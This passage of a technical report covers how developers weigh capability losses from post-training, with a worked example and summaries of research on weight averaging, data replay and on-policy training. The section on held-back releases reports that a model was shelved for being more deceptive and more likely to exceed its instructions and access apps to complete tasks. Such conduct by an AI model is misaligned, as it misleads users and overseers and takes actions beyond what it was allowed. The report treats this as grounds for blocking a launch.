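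The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers, the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

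Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and promised more sensitive ones that run continuously on its live systems. Other developers can run similar tests by sending a fixed set of prompts through the live product every day, on each type of hardware, and comparing the results with those from the same weights in a controlled test. The set should include long sessions and sessions that resume after a break, since single-prompt tests alone would have missed the caching bug.

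## Deciding whether to release, retrain or repair

A developer with several candidate checkpoints needs a rule for weighing gains against losses. One option is a weighted average, in which a gain in one ability can make up for a loss in another. The developer can instead set separate limits and reject any checkpoint that loses more than a fixed amount of any protected ability, however much it gains elsewhere. A third option is to plot gains against losses on a trade-off curve and discard a checkpoint if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

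Developers use weighted averages, separate limits and trade-off curves. The average of a benchmark suite is a weighted average with equal weights. One such average, over six tests, rose when Llama 3 Base was trained with SimPO, even though GSM8K fell by 15 points. OpenAI moved toward separate limits after the GPT-4o rollback, when it decided that problems such as deception could block a launch even if A/B results were good. Researchers who compare remedies for forgetting often use trade-off curves.

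### A worked decision

In this invented example, a developer compares three candidates with the old checkpoint. Each win rate is against that checkpoint, so its own score is 50% by definition.

| Checkpoint | Win rate | Math | Code | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 80 | 70 | 62.5 |
| A | 66 | 72 | 68 | 68.0 |
| B | 54 | 79.5 | 70 | 64.4 |
| C | 62 | 77 | 69 | 67.5 |

The weighted average gives half the weight to the win rate and a quarter each to math and code. A ranks first because 16 points of win rate outweigh eight points of math and two of code. With equal weights, C would lead A by 69.3 to 68.7, so the result depends on the choice of weights.

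Suppose the developer sets a non-inferiority margin of two points for math and for code, and picks the checkpoint with the highest win rate among those that pass. If each test has 4,000 problems and a tenth of the answers flip between right and wrong, the 95% interval extends about one point either side of the measured drop. B's math loss could be as large as 1.5 points, so B passes. C lost three points in math and A lost eight, so both fail.

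None of the three candidates on the trade-off curve beats another on everything, so the developer still has to decide how much win rate a point of math or code is worth. Moving from B to C gains eight points of win rate and loses 3.5 points of math and code combined, or about 2.3 points gained for each point lost. Moving from C to A gains only four points and loses six, or about 0.7 gained for each point lost. Many people would therefore stop at C.

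Choosing by weighted average hurts people who ask for math. If their questions resemble the test, A gives them 80 more wrong answers per thousand, while the people who benefit are mostly asking for something else. With separate limits, chat users have to wait for a better model, and the developer has to pay for more training. C spreads the burden more evenly, but math users still get 30 more wrong answers per thousand, and they had no say in how math losses were weighed against chat gains.

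Separate limits are the best rule for math, code and safety, because users often can't see losses in these areas and so can't avoid them. A weighted average is fine for choosing among checkpoints that meet these limits. The curve is most useful for deciding what to work on next. In the example, the developer could release B now and try to repair C, which has a much higher win rate and misses only the math limit.

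### How large a drop matters in use

The same drop in accuracy can affect users very differently depending on the starting score. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of wrong answers, while a fall from 50% to 48% increases it by 4%. If math makes up 5% of a million daily requests, a two-point drop means about 1,000 more wrong answers a day. Both calculations assume that the test resembles users' requests, which may not be true of hard coding benchmarks.

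Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a natural experiment to test this. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The directive applied to everyone at once, so the switch did not depend on which developers wanted it or what they were working on.

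Hua compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within seven days. The analysis adjusted for each developer's usual merge rate and for daily changes that both groups shared. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

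Five voluntary upgrades from earlier and later in the year gave a similar result. The new models scored about 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate of the 1,208 developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check also barely changed (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0).

The result is weaker because the merge rate had little room to rise. During the ban, the Fable 5 group merged about 92% of its pull requests within a week. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of the interval, would have halved the share left unmerged. The data therefore do not rule out a large improvement on the few changes that the older model could not finish.

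A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. An author would still merge a request with a bug they had missed, or one that had needed an extra hour of corrections before they opened it.

Hua could identify the model only when a pull request named it, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests did. The estimate for the ban is based on about 7% of the group's work in that period. When access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests in the sample named Fable 5. Adjusting for this gives an effect of +2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

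Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model can already do. That is plausible, since most requests succeeded with either model. If so, a loss confined to very hard problems may do most users little harm, while a loss on routine tasks would do them a lot. But the study compares successive models from one company and does not show that an 11-point drop is always safe. Someone who relies on the model for hard problems could lose much more than the average user.

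Developers who set a margin from their own usage data should compare the same people on the same kind of work. When Hua pooled everyone's requests over seven days in July and August, those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those naming Fable 5. Among requests from the same developer on the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant, so most of the apparent advantage came from differences in which developers used each model and on which projects.

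### Releases held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task.

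Gangwar (2026) explains in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Deception does more damage in a model that works for longer without supervision, so a limit on deception is the right rule here. A weighted average would miss this interaction because it treats abilities as separate, and it could have favored releasing the model. Outsiders would need the test scores and the limits to judge how far the model fell short.

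The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the year because of its cybersecurity ability, then released it in stages, starting with a limited set of organizations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It therefore needed stronger safeguards before release.

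Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company should not make such decisions alone. The objection is reasonable because a deceptive agent could harm many people who are not its developer's customers. Losses in math and code, by contrast, mainly affect users. Developers sometimes accept these losses, as Alibaba did with Qwen3 in exchange for better tool use.

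### Averaging the weights

The cheapest repair is to average the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{before}+\lambda\,\theta_{after}$$

This is the old checkpoint at $\lambda=0$ and the new one at $\lambda=1$. Values in between produce other checkpoints without further training.

Averaging C with the old checkpoint is worth doing only if the result keeps more of C's win rate, for the same loss in math, than a straight line between the two checkpoints' scores would give. If the scores did follow a straight line, keeping a third of the change would give a win rate of 54% and a math score of 79, which is no better than B.

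*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested weight averaging on a model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the model's weights from before and after RLHF, and compared the results with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Every method that reduced forgetting also reduced the reward, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. The tests covered reading, common sense and translation, so they provide little evidence about math or code.

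Lin and colleagues attribute the result to features that different tasks share. Two versions of a model may rely on partly different features for the same task, and averaging lets the model use both. They found that averaging the lower layers improved both the reward and the scores on language tests, and they developed a version of the method that uses a different value of $\lambda$ for each part of the network.

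Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried averaging on newer models and also measured calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|acc_b-conf_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, out of $n$ in total. Zero is perfect. These are results on MMLU-Pro:

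| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than three points in each case, but calibration became much worse. If the tuned 12B model was overconfident at every confidence level, its confidence averaged about 93%, while only 40% of its answers were right. This loss matters to anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

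Averaging the models from before and after tuning recovered much of the lost calibration. On GPQA, the averaged Llama 3.1 8B, with $\lambda$ at 0.7, had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Accuracy was 33.0% for the averaged model, 31.5% for the original and 29.1% for the tuned model. GPQA has at most 546 questions, so the averaged model's 1.5-point lead over the original could easily be due to chance.

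The evidence for higher accuracy is stronger on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions. The best averages of the two larger Gemma models beat the tuned versions by more than four points, though part of that gain only recovered accuracy lost in tuning. Hu and colleagues also marked the best value of $\lambda$ after seeing the test scores, which favors values that scored well by chance, but they report that a fixed value of 0.5 works well across tests.

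Thede et al. and Harmon et al. found no reliable benefit from merging weights in their studies of forgetting. The gain in calibration is large enough to take seriously, but developers should not count on averaging weights to restore math or coding ability. Averaging takes so little compute that they should still try it, choosing $\lambda$ on one set of problems and measuring the result on another.

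After averaging checkpoints, a team has to rerun the whole regression suite because the average is a new model. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as they moved toward the pre-trained weights, which had no safety training. Averaging with the last released checkpoint is safer than averaging with a pre-trained one.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes data for older abilities into the new training, so changes that damage those abilities raise the training loss. PPO-ptx did this with pre-training text. The main difficulty is deciding how much of each kind of data to use.

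Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, propose a method called RECAP that adjusts the balance during training. For each objective $k$, it measures how fast the loss has been falling, $c_k$, and how much it fluctuates, $i_k$. The weight of each objective is then

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}},$$

where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ controls how much the weights can differ. An objective that has stopped improving and become stable, such as using the right answer format, gets less weight. One that is still improving or fluctuating gets more.

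RECAP was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles both images and text. LISA tests whether the model can pick out part of an image from a description, MathVerse contains math problems with diagrams, and OCRBench v2 tests whether the model can read text in images.

| Training | LISA | MathVerse | OCRBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.13 | 26.29 | 39.49 |
| Reasoning only | 57.58 | 40.74 | 38.55 |
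| Replay with fixed weights | 65.18 | 36.07 | 38.06 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 40.83 | 39.72 |

Reasoning training lowered only two of the nine test scores that Phan and colleagues report, LISA and OCRBench v2. Replay with fixed weights restored the LISA score but not the OCRBench v2 score, and it lost about a third of the gain on MathVerse. RECAP avoided both losses and kept the full gain in math.

It is less clear that the changing weights were responsible. Phan and colleagues set $T$ to 5, which keeps the weights close together. Late in training, $c$ was about 1 for many objectives, while $i$ was about 0 for format and 0.3 for correct reasoning, so the ratio of the weights for those two was only $e^{0.3/5}\approx1.06$. The weights can differ more early in training. Variation between training runs may also explain part of RECAP's lead over ordinary replay.

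Replay works only if developers have suitable data. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pre-training text as they had RLHF data, but on two of three benchmarks the results were still worse than with model averaging. They suggest that the sample was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. Replaying problems that test the ability that declined is more practical than covering everything. For C, that means adding math problems to the preference or reinforcement learning stage.

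### Training on the model's own samples

SFT usually trains a model on text from people or another model. It raises the probability of that text even if the model would almost never write it, which may disturb other behavior. Reinforcement learning trains on responses the model already writes some of the time, so it can make good ones more common with less disruption.

*Retaining by Doing* measured the difference. The next table gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. The SFT responses came from a 70B Llama model, and the other tasks always included competition math and two safety tests. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

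| Model and target task | SFT, gain / drop | GRPO, gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT did better on instruction following, but it caused larger drops in every row. SFT on Countdown cut the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to 0.0%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0%. A win rate of zero suggests that the model had started to answer every request as if it were a puzzle, so it probably still has some of the abilities it seems to have lost.

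Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not explain the smaller drops. The timing of the samples matters more. The model still forgot a lot after SFT on correct responses it had written before training began. One 1B Llama model trained on MMLU dropped 34.6 points with its own early responses and 28.9 points with the larger model's responses.

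One version of SFT collects new responses from the current model at the start of each pass over the data. In tests on two Qwen models, it matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting. It takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new samples at every step, but developers still need a way to pick out the correct responses, which is easy for math with known answers and much harder for open-ended chat.

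The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far from anything the model already did. Lowering the learning rate is a simpler way to reduce forgetting under SFT, but the models then learned less of the target task, even with more passes over the data.

### Choosing a checkpoint before the last stage

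Developers often pick the SFT checkpoint with the best score and pass it to the team that runs reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show that this can lead to a worse final model. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO, and averaged the results over seven math benchmarks.

With Qwen3 4B, repeating the SFT data for more passes raised the score after SFT well above the original model's but lowered the final score, measured after reinforcement learning. With Mistral NeMo 12B, the SFT score kept rising for up to four passes, but the final score stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the SFT score quickly but led to a lower final score than training on a random selection. In one set of Llama experiments, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation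 in the final score.

This is probably because heavy SFT makes a model's answers less varied, so GRPO has fewer rare correct answers to reward. A model that always uses the same approach may get easy problems right every time but never solve harder ones.

Kang and colleagues tried to predict the final ranking of models from pass@64. When they varied the SFT data, pass@64 had a rank correlation with final performance of 0.94 for Llama 3 8B and 0.98 for Mistral NeMo, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the average score. The loss on unseen SFT examples also predicted performance well when the data came from one source, because it rose when a model overfit. But it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets, since some datasets are harder to predict than others.

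These results cover only math and one reinforcement learning algorithm. Kang and colleagues also report the best result from several runs and checkpoints for each model, so a typical single run would do somewhat worse. Even so, the differences are large enough that developers should measure pass@64 before discarding an SFT checkpoint and, if their budget allows, try a short reinforcement learning run on two or three candidates.

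A loss at an early stage can also disappear later. Cheng and colleagues' tool-use model lost 20 points on text-only math after SFT, then passed its original score after reinforcement learning. Developers should record losses at every stage, but apply the release limits to the checkpoint that users will get.
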